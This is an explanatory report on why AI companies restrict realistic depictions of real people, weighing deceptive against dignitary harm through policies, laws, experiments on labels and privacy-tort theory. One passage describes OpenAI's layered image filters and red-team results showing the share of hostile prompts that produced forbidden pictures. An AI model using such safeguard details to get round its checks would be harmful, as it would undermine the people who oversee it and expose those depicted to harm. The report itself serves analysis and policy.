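# Deception, consent and dignity as grounds for AI rules on depicting real people

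## How AI companies restrict depictions of real people

Generative AI systems, which produce text, images, audio or video on request, can depict real people as easily as invented ones. A user can ask for a short story about a living singer, a cartoon of a prime minister or a fake photograph of a neighbour. The companies that run these systems restrict such depictions by writing rules for customers, training their models to refuse some requests and filtering outputs. Legislators have also passed laws, mainly on sexual images.

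Restrictions on depicting real people address two kinds of harm. Deceptive harm is harm that follows from an audience's false belief about a real person or event. Dignitary harm is injury to the depicted person's standing as someone owed respect, and it can occur even when every viewer knows the picture is fake. Companies often write a single rule with both harms in mind and do not state which one justifies it. A caption reading "AI-generated" solves the problem with a fake nude if the problem is that people believe it, but not if the problem is that the woman in it never agreed. A rule's ground is the reason that justifies it and therefore determines what it covers. The possible grounds here are deception, lack of consent and degradation.

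### Where deepfakes came from

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, audio clip or video of a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say on that occasion. Researchers were already altering footage of faces in 1997, when a system called Video Rewrite made people in existing film appear to mouth the words of a different soundtrack. The word "deepfake", a blend of "deep learning" and "fake", was the username of a Reddit member who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses on the performers' bodies. Cole (2017), in *AI-Assisted Fake Porn Is Here and We’re All F**ked*, drew wide attention to the videos that December, beginning with one that used the face of the actor Gal Gadot. By mid-January 2018, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*, members of Reddit groups devoted to the videos had built FakeApp, a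 program that made the method easy to use. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found that 96% of deepfakes were pornographic, and that 99% of those put women's faces onto the bodies of porn actors. The philosopher Claire Benn cites the count in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* (2025) and points out that academic discussion has nonetheless focused on politics and public trust. The count predates the tools that make a convincing picture from one typed sentence.

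### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for a photograph of a named US senator handing out groceries at a food bank. The senator has never been there, and the user plans to post the picture without a caption. OpenAI is a convenient example because it publishes a document for each stage the request passes through.

The user has already accepted a usage policy, the published terms on what customers may not do with the company's AI. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid using a person's likeness (the features by which others can recognise someone, such as face, body, voice or name) without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity. The food-bank picture looks like a plain breach. The policy may deter users from making such a picture, but it cannot stop them. OpenAI monitors use, takes reports of misuse and can cut off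 an offender's access, but only if someone notices the breach. Users can appeal if they think the company has made a mistake.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes at length how the company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI trains them to follow it. Every instruction in it has a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in conversation, and only OpenAI can change a system-level rule. Developers or users can set aside instructions at lower levels. In the October 2025 version, privacy has root-level protection and the restriction on erotica is at system level. The rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals is at user level, so a user can lift it by asking. OpenAI gives the example of a short, balding professor who wants the model to roast him. The *Model Spec* also has a root-level ban on content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or group,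 but this does not cover political content for a broad audience, such as a food-bank picture posted publicly.

OpenAI's models do not always behave as its Model Spec describes. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of present behaviour, that training can lag behind the text, and that the Spec covers the model, not the whole product. Monitoring and enforcement are separate layers, so that one may catch what another misses.

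The product's filters do the actual stopping. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for a recent image generator, names more convincing deepfakes of real people as a risk of the tool's greater realism and lays out the checks in order:

1. A language model reads the request and refuses it if it appears to break policy.
2. If the request goes on, a second model examines the text and any photograph that the user has uploaded, and can block generation.
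3. The same monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

OpenAI tested its whole system, including the filters, with prompts that its staff had designed to produce forbidden images. With one of the two new models, 77.0% of the prompts produced a harmless picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden picture that a user would have seen. Among sexual prompts, the filters blocked 89.1% and 0.52% got through. Among political prompts, 90.4% produced a harmless picture and 0.35% got through. The share that got through was higher, at 1.64%, in a mixed category that includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. Because the test used hostile prompts and automated grading, the results don't show how often ordinary users obtain such pictures. They also don't show how often the filters refuse innocent requests, since every prompt aimed at a forbidden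 result.

A harder problem is that the filters work only from the prompt and the pictures. They cannot check whether the senator ever visited the food bank, whether her office approved the picture, or what caption the user will add. OpenAI has tried to supply some of these missing facts through product design. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely*, its video tool Sora let people record their own face and voice as a "character", decide who could use it and withdraw access at any time, and the company took measures to block public figures outside that feature. This is an opt-in system, in which a person may be depicted only after agreeing. For still images in ChatGPT, the company chose an opt-out system for public figures in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, so a senator may be depicted until she objects. To help others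 identify synthetic images, OpenAI attaches a record of origin to each picture file in an industry format called C2PA and embeds an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID. Both are labels in the broad sense of any notice, visible or embedded, that content is AI-made, fictional or satirical, but neither is visible in the picture itself.

People can complain about depictions of them that a company's restrictions fail to stop, and these complaints sometimes change the product. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) reported that OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora in October 2025 after his estate objected to users' videos, including one of King swearing during a famous speech. The company acknowledged strong free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but held that public figures and their families should ultimately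 control the use of their likeness. In its public statement, OpenAI called the videos disrespectful and did not cite deception as a reason for the pause.

American law gives the complaint some force when the image is sexual. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. These are sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, real or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without that person's agreement. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, began enforcing this duty on May 19, 2026, and its chairman had already written to fifteen large companies to remind them of it (FTC, 2026). A person whose request goes unanswered can report the platform through a government website, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*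 (2026). Platforms that don't comply face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The senator could not use this procedure because her picture is not intimate. A bill to create a reporting and removal process for AI deepfakes cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* notes that a few senators had raised First Amendment concerns, which they thought they could resolve before a full Senate vote.

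The law matters most where AI companies have no control, as when someone runs face-swapping software on a home computer and no chatbot's usage policy or filters apply. American and European laws cover different acts. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the American crime as "knowingly publishing" authentic or synthetic intimate images, so making an image and keeping it private is not covered. The European Union's ban took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers selling, deploying or using an AI system that generates realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, according to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.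 The ban applies whether or not the material is published or anyone believes it is real.

Jarovsky also explains that a grace period ended on the same day for providers of older generative systems, who must now mark their output as AI-generated in machine-readable form. That duty does concern the food-bank picture, but it requires only a mark and would not stop the picture from circulating.

Laws aimed at tools have their own problems. Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" technology, software that makes fake nudes from ordinary photographs, and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for such apps or for xAI but considers the Minnesota law far too broad and pretty clearly unconstitutional. In Europe, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*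 (2026) reported a day after the ban began that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable, though one day is too soon to judge the law.

### Three questions to ask of any depiction

The people behind these controls had different reasons for them. King's estate wanted respect for him after his death, while the European legislators wanted consent. OpenAI's clause on likeness covers both consent and confusion about what is authentic. Three questions help distinguish these reasons.

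The test for deception is whether an ordinary viewer, seeing a depiction as its maker presented it, might form a false belief about a real person or event. A clear label usually prevents this while it stays attached, but people crop pictures and repost clips without their captions, so a depiction can become misleading as it spreads.

Consent counts only if the person agreed to the specific depiction. Someone who posts a holiday photograph has not agreed to a nude version of it. Benn argues that even someone who consents to a sexual act must separately consent to a picture of it.

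Another question is whether the depiction degrades the person, meaning that it presents them as contemptible, ridiculous or an object for other people's use. Of the three questions, this one leaves the most room for disagreement because it requires a judgement about meaning. The answer also doesn't depend on the other two. The balding professor agrees to be mocked and no reader is deceived, but the roast could still degrade him.

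### Eight test cases

The eight cases below keep the same names throughout the report. All of them deliberately involve a person who did not agree to the depiction, since agreement would make most of them easy. Agreement would not settle the case of the flattering fake photograph, because the picture would mislead a senator's voters just as much if she approved it.

Two cases involve sexual images. In the case of the labelled sexual image, someone posts an explicit AI-made picture of an identifiable woman with a prominent notice that it is fake. In the case of the private sexual image, a man uses AI to make an explicit picture of a colleague, keeps it on his own computer and never shows it to anyone.

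Three of the cases involve politicians. The humiliating cartoon shows a sitting prime minister as a wailing baby in a nappy. The flattering fake photograph is the unlabelled picture of the senator at the food bank. The fake video with real words is a realistic, unlabelled clip in which a minister appears to speak their own written statement to camera, word for word.

The labelled crime story about a living celebrity is a prose story, marked as fiction, in which a famous singer, identified by their real name, commits a murder. The fake tirade is an unlabelled clip in which a private person, such as a schoolteacher, seems to shout abuse at a stranger. The friend in costume is a photograph that someone has edited to put a friend in a suit of armour and shared in a group chat, where everybody can see that it is a joke.

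| Case | Could it mislead? | Did the person agree? | Does it degrade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sexual image | No | No | Yes |
| Private sexual image | No | No | Yes, by its content |
| Humiliating cartoon of a head of government | No | No | Yes |
| Flattering fake photograph | Yes | No | No |
| Real words in a fake video | Yes, about the occasion | No | No |
| Labelled crime story about a living celebrity | No | No | Arguable |
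| Fake tirade | Yes | No | Yes |
| Friend in costume | No | No | No |

Some of these answers are open to challenge. The minister's clip accurately conveys the minister's position but misleads viewers about what the minister did, and people will disagree about how much that matters. The private sexual image is marked "yes" for degradation because of what it shows, but philosophers dispute whether a picture that nobody else ever sees can harm anyone's standing. The answer for the crime story depends largely on how it is told. Readers may find a murder in an absurd plot affectionate, but they may see a realistic one that dwells on the singer's cruelty as an attack, even with a disclaimer.

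## Deceptive harm

Three of the eight test cases could mislead someone: the flattering fake photograph, the fake video with real words and the fake tirade. Separating three words that people often use interchangeably helps show how these cases differ. A depiction is false if it shows something that did not happen. It is misleading if, as presented, it is likely to give an ordinary viewer a false belief about a real person or event. It is deceptive if the person presenting it wants viewers to form that belief.

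Deceptive harm, despite its name, requires only that someone is led to a false belief, not that anyone intended to deceive them. Someone who reposts the food-bank photograph in good faith can therefore cause it by misleading followers. The labelled crime story is entirely false but misleads nobody, so it causes no deceptive harm.

### When a fake is dishonest

Flattery and Miller (2024) argue in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* that people act dishonestly when they intentionally distort the facts as they see them, in a context they understand to be factual. A context is factual if the person believes that getting the facts right matters there and that many people will expect it. A news feed is normally a factual context, unlike a superhero film.

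Lying is the most obvious form of dishonesty. Another is saying something true in the hope that the audience will infer something false. Flattery and Miller also include what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, where the speaker wants an audience to do something and doesn't care whether the words are true. This probably covers a lot of fakes. If a user posts a fake picture of a senator to get shares and has no view on whether anyone will believe it, the user can truthfully deny trying to fool people, but Flattery and Miller would still call the post dishonest.

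Context can also keep a fake from being deceptive. In 2019 a video circulated with the actor Steve Buscemi's face on Jennifer Lawrence's body, and the mismatch was so obvious that no reasonable viewer would have thought it was real. The same is true of the friend in costume. A realistic fake can also be honest if its maker posts it on a forum that everyone knows is for fakes.

A single fake usually conveys several false claims. Flattery and Miller imagine a man who puts the face of a public figure, Dana, into a pornographic film and posts it as real. Viewers who believe it are wrong about what Dana did, what her body looks like, whether anyone filmed her, and whether she knew and consented.

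A technology company once made a recording in which John F. Kennedy seems to deliver the speech he was due to give on the day of his assassination. Flattery and Miller accept that such a recording conveys something true and worthwhile, but they judge it partly dishonest because Kennedy never gave the speech. The minister's clip is partly dishonest in the same way, since it also shows an event that never happened. This matters more if voters take the fluent delivery as evidence that an ailing minister is well. Flattery and Miller don't claim that dishonesty is always wrong, and give the example of families who lied to the Gestapo about the Jews they were hiding.

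An AI company cannot apply this account directly, because honesty depends on what the user intends and where the picture will appear, and its filters cannot detect either. But the company can estimate how likely a picture is to mislead people if it circulates, so a rule grounded in deception has to be based on that risk.

### Who is harmed

Viewers are the obvious victims, because they act on what they believe. *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the philosophical literature, lists a fraud from late 2019 in which criminals used a fake voice to cheat the chief executive of a British energy firm out of roughly £200,000. The harm to the senator's voters is less tangible. They may re-elect her partly for a kindness she never did, and she gains from their mistake.

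The main victim of the fake tirade is the schoolteacher it depicts. Parents who believe the clip may want the teacher sacked. American law recognises this type of injury under defamation and false light. The teacher also has to use time and credibility to publicly deny the clip, which would be unnecessary if nobody were likely to believe it.

Even amateurish fakes can do substantial damage. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) compared homemade political deepfakes with the same misinformation as text and as synthetic audio, using 443 participants. The videos planted false memories of invented scandals and in some cases cut reported voting intention by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than text. If deception is the ground for a rule, a company has no obvious reason to restrict fake videos of a politician while letting its chatbot write equally false news stories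 about the same person.

### What fakes do to genuine recordings

A fake can also harm people who never see it, by making genuine recordings less useful. Most of what anyone knows about public events comes from other people's accounts. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, argues that recordings help to keep those accounts accurate, sometimes by correcting them. Richard Nixon denied involvement in the Watergate cover-up for months, until he had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. In 2018 a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released a recording from her phone. He went on denying it, but few people believed him and he soon resigned.

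Rini thinks a less obvious effect matters more. People who know that a camera or phone may be recording have a reason to tell the truth, even if they are not especially honest. Recordings therefore act as a backstop for testimony about public events, including events that nobody filmed.

Rini mainly fears that after enough public arguments over whether some tape is real, anyone caught on tape will be able to call it fake, and the incentive to speak truthfully will weaken. Rini is less worried that people will believe fakes. An early case came from Gabon in late 2018, when President Ali Bongo appeared in a video months after a stroke and some opponents claimed that a machine had generated it. The video was probably genuine, but Rini notes that the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt.

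In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), the philosopher Don Fallis uses probability to reach a similar conclusion. He uses Brian Skyrms's account of information, in which a signal carries information about an event if the signal is more likely when the event happened than when it didn't. The greater the difference, the more information the signal carries. Cavedon-Taylor relays Fallis's comparison with coral snakes, whose red, yellow and black bands show that they are venomous. If harmless king snakes with similar bands multiply, the bands become a less reliable sign of venom, even though the coral snakes have not changed.

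Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe, then watches a clip that seems to show the minister taking one.

| | Chance of such a clip if the minister took the bribe | Chance if the minister did not | Ratio | Viewer's belief after watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes are rare | 45% | 0.5% | 90 | 91% |
| Fakes are common | 45% | 15% | 3 | 25% |

The last column comes from multiplying odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. If a clip is 90 times as likely to appear if the bribe happened as if it didn't, the odds become 90 to 9, or about 91%. If it is only 3 times as likely, they become 3 to 9, or 25%. Genuine clips are equally common in both rows. The viewer in the second row reasons correctly and is not deceived, but may let a corrupt minister off because the clip is no longer strong evidence.

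More footage could make up for the weaker evidence from each clip if the clips were independent. Four independent clips, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 81, which is almost as strong as a single clip used to be. But Rini points out that someone who can fake one recording can easily fake a second to support it, and then the clips are not independent.

The history of photography gives some reason for doubt. People have known for decades that photographs can be doctored, as they were by Stalin's censors, and public life did not collapse. Rini takes this objection seriously but replies that video with sound is more gripping than still photographs and easier to corroborate with further fakes. Critics of the more apocalyptic predictions can answer that recordings owed much of their trustworthiness to editors, archivists, courts and penalties for forgery, and that people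 can adapt these safeguards to new tools.

The philosopher Keith Raymond Harris similarly replies that a video's strength as evidence depends on its source as well as its content, so the ratio in the table can differ between publishers. If a broadcaster checks its footage well enough to keep false clips at 0.5%, the ratio for its clips stays at 90, while the ratio for clips from anonymous accounts falls to 3. In *Real Fakes*, which discusses Fallis's proposal, Harris suggests that the simpler effects matter most in practice, namely that fakes make people believe false things and stop them believing true ones.

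Harris's point about sources seems right for broadcasters but much weaker for bystanders. The Japanese reporter's recording was powerful because listeners could trust it without having to trust her. If a recording is only as credible as the reputation of the person who made it, it is just more testimony, and people without a reputation to draw on lose the most.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) provide some experimental evidence about the size of this effect in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. They showed American participants a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, "John Carter", admits in a bar to taking a bribe. Some saw an unaltered film of an actor and others a face-swapped version. Of the 39 who saw the unaltered film without any warning, 90% judged Carter guilty because of it. Of another 38 who were falsely told that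 the same film was a deepfake, 66% did. A third group read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. They were no more inclined than the unwarned group to call the film fake, but their average rating of Carter's guilt, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 1.49, compared with 2.18 in the unwarned group.

Just thinking about fakes made people trust a real confession somewhat less, as Fallis would predict. But two-thirds of viewers kept believing a genuine film even after being told it was fake. The groups were small, but the results look more like a gradual loss of trust than a collapse.

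Realistic, unlabelled fakes make real footage less informative, but no single picture does much of this damage. The argument therefore suits a company setting rules for millions of requests better than it suits a decision about one user's request. It also gives the company a reason to restrict these fakes even when they are kind or the person shown has approved them.

### Whether labels remove the harm

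If false belief is what makes a fake harmful, a label that prevents the false belief should remove the harm. Flattery and Miller set a fairly demanding standard for honest labelling. They think distributing a labelled deepfake is probably honest if the distributor adds the label to prevent deception and believes it will work. A distributor who expects the label to fail is still dishonest, as is one who adds it only to satisfy the law while hoping that some viewers miss it.

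To test whether labels work, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran two experiments from MIT with 7,579 Americans in late 2023 (*Labeling AI-generated media online*, 2025). They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading. Only some posts had a label, shown in a small banner under the image. Participants said whether they would share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

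Labels had a real but small effect on belief, lowering it by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.25 puts the average person who saw a label at about the 40th percentile of those who did not. Wording made some difference. In the second experiment, a banner that called the image both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

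In both experiments, the plain "AI-generated" label, the one closest to what several large platforms use, barely changed how willing people said they were to share the post. People may share a picture they doubt because it is funny or supports their side, and their followers then have to judge it for themselves. Some participants also said they had not noticed the banner, even though they saw only one post.

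A small average effect could just mean that many people overlook or distrust labels, so a harder test is whether a fake still influences viewers who accept that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in three experiments with 673 participants in total. In some conditions, participants first received a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, the warning cut the share who judged Carter guilty based on the face-swapped confession from 86% to 47%. In the third, which used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, the share fell from 88% to 56%.

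Clark and Lewandowsky then excluded participants who had not believed the warning. Among the 52 people in the first experiment who accepted that the video was fake, 54% still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty, compared with 12% of a control group that heard the same scene with slot machine noise obscuring the incriminating words. In the later experiments, 45% and 50% of those who accepted that the video was fake did the same. A fake confession is not evidence of guilt or innocence, so the sensible answer was "impossible to say", the midpoint of the scale.

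These results may overstate the problem. Carter and the influencer do not exist, and participants may have answered as people do when discussing a film, calling a character a murderer even though they know the actor was pretending. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the framing of the task could explain part of the effect.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, replicated the basic finding in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. In the video, a fake witness accuses a local politician of a hit-and-run. A specific warning made people less sure of the politician's guilt, but they remained more suspicious than a control group who had only read about the crash. Even a warning combined with a voiceover describing the witness as a convicted fraudster removed only about half of the video's effect.

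This study also used an invented case, and its control group never heard the accusation in any form. Some of the remaining suspicion might therefore come from hearing a name linked to a crime, and a written rumour could have had the same effect. The warning also said only that the content was "likely to be false", so a little suspicion was reasonable. Spearing and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people who discard the accusation have no other account of who was driving and fall back on the one they were given.

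Similarly, a study in *Communication Research*, described in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026), found that deepfakes lowered support for the politicians they targeted even among viewers who suspected a fake, and that fact-checks did not fully repair the damage. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* reports some contrary evidence from a follow-up with 300 people, which found no lasting measurable change in beliefs or memories after participants were debriefed. But a researcher's debriefing is much more thorough than a one-line banner, and few people who scroll past a fake will ever be debriefed.

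Participants in all these experiments could see the label, but a fake may lose its label when it is reposted. Flattery and Miller argue that anyone who releases a fake to a broad public can foresee this, and so cannot honestly rely on a small watermark. They base this on what a distributor should expect, not on data about how often labels disappear. A notice built into the content is harder to remove but can still fail. Some viewers believed a crude deepfake published by a Flemish socialist party in 2018, in which Donald Trump urges Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement, even though he then says that climate change is fake, "just like this video".

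A label is therefore a partial remedy. For the senator's photograph, a prominent notice in the image would probably prevent most of the harm, and the rest might be tolerable. The schoolteacher has more to lose from the minority who miss or ignore a label, so a company that cares about deception has reason to refuse the tirade instead of labelling it.

The leftover influence counts as deceptive harm only when it includes a false belief. Viewers who know that the tirade is fake may still conclude from it, without good reason, that the teacher is abusive. If they are wrong, the resulting harm is deceptive. But they might believe nothing false and simply feel some distaste whenever they see the teacher. Harris has argued that fakes can create damaging associations of this sort without any belief. The deception ground doesn't cover that harm, however reliably fakes cause it.

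### Cases that deception cannot explain

Rini quotes a request for a deepfake that was meant to ruin a man's reputation even if it fooled no one. In early 2018, someone on Reddit's deepfakes forum asked for a fake video of Ramzan Kadyrov having sex with another man. Kadyrov, the Chechen leader, has been accused of ordering the killing of gay people. The poster predicted: "Everyone will know it's fake, but his reputation will be done."

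A rule grounded only in deception gives no grounds for restricting the humiliating cartoon, the labelled crime story or the friend in costume. Most people would probably welcome that result for the cartoon and the costume. It is harder to accept for the crime story if the story dwells on the singer's cruelty, but any complaint she has is not about what readers believe, since the story is labelled as fiction.

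The labelled sexual image is a more serious problem. Deception gives some reason to forbid it, because the notice may get cropped and some viewers may think differently of the woman despite reading it. But this objection weakens as labels improve, and if it were the only one, a label that nobody could remove or ignore would make the image acceptable. It is hard to believe that the woman would then have nothing to complain about. Members of the Reddit groups where deepfakes began knew that they were watching fakes. Flattery and Miller conclude that posting a fake on such a forum, with no hope of its spreading further, is most likely not dishonest but may be wrong for other reasons.

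The private sexual image is even harder to object to on grounds of deception, because it has no audience. Flattery and Miller are unsure about a fake that its maker never means to share, but lean towards saying that making it is not dishonest, since the maker doesn't misrepresent facts to anyone. Nor does the image make genuine recordings less credible, because it never circulates. If the man's computer were hacked, a stranger might mistake the image for a photograph. Stamping "fake" across the whole image would address that risk, but it would give his colleague little reason to feel reassured.

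## Dignitary harm

The colleague in the private sexual image objects to being used this way, whether or not anyone believes the image is real. Philosophers and lawyers often call this a complaint about dignity. The word has several meanings, and not all of them could support a rule about pictures.

### Rank, worth and treatment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity* distinguishes four main meanings: composure, living up to one's standards, rank, and equal worth. The first two concern how people behave. Everyone loses composure sometimes, and an AI company has no duty to make people look poised. Rank and equal worth matter more for rules on depicting real people.

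The older meaning of dignity is rank. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 defined it as "rank of elevation", so a duke had more dignity than his groom. The newer meaning is equal worth, a status that every human being has without earning it. This meaning had no firm place in English before about 1830, but by 1948 it was in the opening sentence of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron connects the two meanings. He argues that modern societies kept the idea of high rank and extended it to everyone, mainly by turning the privileges of nobles into human rights.

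The philosopher Michael Rosen adds a further meaning of dignity, respectful treatment. Another philosopher, Stephen Darwall, helps make this more precise by distinguishing two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's merits, which people can lose by behaving badly. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to a fact about someone when deciding what to do, such as that she is a person with a say over how others use her body. For example, a voter who despises a minister still owes the minister recognition respect, but not esteem.

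Recognition respect, which means treating others as people of equal worth, is the part of dignity best suited to protection by a content rule. If equal worth is inherent, no picture can take it away. Some philosophers, including Suzy Killmister, think dignity depends on social recognition and that other people can destroy it, but even then a rule could protect it only by regulating how people treat each other. A rule that protected rank would give the most protection to the people who need it least, because a prime minister would have a stronger claim against a cartoonist than a schoolteacher would have against a bully.

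### Being harmed and being wronged

An act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and wrongs them if it violates a claim they have on others. A baker who opens a better shop across the street harms the old baker without wronging anyone. A stranger who slips into an empty house and leaves no trace wrongs the owner, even though the owner loses nothing and never finds out. This is a bare wrong, an act that wrongs someone without harming them.

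Dignitary harm can involve both losses to the person depicted and a wrong that doesn't depend on those losses. If colleagues pass round a sexual image of a woman that is labelled as AI-generated, she may lose sleep, friends or a promotion. But they have also treated her as something to use, and she could reasonably complain about that even if she suffered none of those losses. A company that counts only measurable losses will miss this complaint.

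### Degradation with consent, and the reverse

People sometimes agree to degrading treatment. In dwarf throwing, for example, bar customers throw a person of short stature who has agreed to take part. *Three Concepts of Dignity*, a survey of how courts use the idea, discusses dwarf throwing under "dignity as coercion", together with bans on full veils, prostitution and pornography. In such cases the state invokes dignity to stop people doing what they have chosen to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* also notes that the concept can lead to strict prohibitions as well as empower individuals. An AI company would be using dignity coercively if it refused to roast the balding professor to protect the professor's own dignity.

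People may also object to being depicted without their consent when the picture isn't contemptuous. Around 1900 a flour company put a flattering picture of a young woman on its advertisements without asking her, and she sued. New York's highest court ruled against her in 1902, and the public outcry was so strong that the state legislature passed a law letting people sue over unauthorised commercial use of their name or picture.

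A more recent example is *Road Runner*, a 2021 documentary about the late chef Anthony Bourdain. The director used an AI-generated voice to read aloud an email Bourdain had written but never spoken. *A Privacy Torts Solution to Postmortem Deepfakes* describes the dispute that followed. The director said Bourdain's loved ones had given their blessing, but Bourdain's ex-wife publicly denied giving hers. The words were Bourdain's own, and the film did not mock him. She objected that he had not agreed, though listeners could also have been misled about whether he ever said the words aloud.

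### Four torts or one

The flour case was an early test of an idea from Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis's 1890 article, *The Right to Privacy*. They were worried about gossip columns and photographers, and argued that the law should protect a person's "inviolate personality". Over the next seventy years American courts decided hundreds of privacy cases without agreeing on what they were protecting.

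William Prosser, the leading American scholar of torts (civil wrongs for which people can sue), sorted these cases in 1960 and concluded that the right to privacy was "four distinct kinds of invasion of four different interests" (quoted in Richards and Solove, *Prosser's Privacy Law*, 2010). He thought the four had almost nothing in common beyond the name "privacy". The table below applies his scheme to the labelled sexual image.

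| Tort | Interest Prosser thought it protected | Does the labelled sexual image fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion on someone's solitude or private affairs | Freedom from mental distress | No, because nobody spied on her |
| Public disclosure of embarrassing private facts | Reputation | No, because the picture discloses no fact |
| Publicity that puts someone in a false light | Reputation | No, if the notice prevents a false impression |
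| Appropriation of someone's name or likeness | Control over a valuable asset | Only if the poster gains some advantage |

Edward Bloustein replied to Prosser in 1964 with *Privacy as an aspect of human dignity*. He argued that each of the four privacy torts protects people from affronts to their dignity, in which he included their independence and integrity. The two men disagreed most clearly about intrusion. According to an essay in *The internet revolution and Jewish law*, Prosser based this tort on mental distress, so he was puzzled that courts let people win without showing serious mental harm. This didn't puzzle Bloustein, because he saw the injury as an affront to dignity, which often causes distress but can occur without it.

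Bloustein's theory also explains an interwar Kentucky case in which a man put up a sign announcing that a Dr Morgan owed him $49.67 and had broken promises to pay. The court held that this violated the doctor's privacy. The sign was accurate, so defamation would have been a poor fit. The complaint was about the treatment of the doctor, who had been put on display.

The two positions are more compatible than they look. Prosser was describing what courts had protected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* points out, while Bloustein was looking for a value that would justify that protection. Bloustein admitted that his terms were somewhat vague. Prosser's categories are easier to apply, but Richards and Solove argue that they left the law with no guiding concept and made it slow to adapt to new technology. The labelled sexual image illustrates their point, because it falls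 outside most of his categories even though it seems like just the kind of thing privacy law should cover. A company that lists forbidden images one by one will be similarly slow to adapt whenever users invent a new kind.

### Defamation and false light

Two legal claims, defamation and false light, require both a falsehood and an injury to dignity. Defamation requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation. False light requires publicity that gives a highly offensive false impression of someone.

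The fake tirade meets both conditions because it is untrue and makes the schoolteacher look abusive. The flattering fake photograph is just as untrue, but most people would not find it offensive to appear kind, so the senator would struggle to sue even if she hated it. The labelled sexual image is grossly offensive, but it is hard to call false because viewers can read in its notice that the scene never happened.

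These claims are therefore a poor model for a general rule about likenesses. They suit cases like the tirade, but a company that copied them would permit any degrading picture that was labelled clearly enough.

### Injuries from fakes that nobody believes

In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) identify less obvious injuries to the people in deepfakes. One is virtual domination, their term for what occurs when someone fabricates a sexual scene featuring a real person who never agreed to it. Members of the Reddit deepfakes forum would casually request a particular actress in a particular sex act. The resulting figure was a composite of two women, and its maker decided everything it did and seemed to want.

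Forum members wanted fakes of specific women, including former girlfriends and acquaintances. Rini and Cohen take this as support for the feminist claim that, for some men, sexual domination is about power as much as physical pleasure. This seems plausible, since anyone who wanted only pornography could already find plenty. The performers whose bodies appeared in the videos had not consented either. Alia James, a retired performer, told the journalist Samantha Cole that the fakes showed a complete lack of respect for the performers as well as the actresses.

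Rini and Cohen argue that a deepfake can also harm someone by forcing them to respond to it. They call this illocutionary harm, meaning the harm of being illegitimately forced to perform a speech act, such as denying or confessing something. In a political legend, which is almost certainly untrue, Lyndon Johnson wanted to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. When an aide objected that nobody would believe it, Johnson replied that he just wanted to make the man deny it. Rini and Cohen imagine the same smear as a deepfake. Most people realise it is fake, but comedians joke about it and reporters keep asking, until the politician has to call a press conference. They argue that this harms the politician even if everyone accepts the denial. Their examples from outside technology include the self-criticisms that the Chinese Communist Party extracted from its members under Mao.

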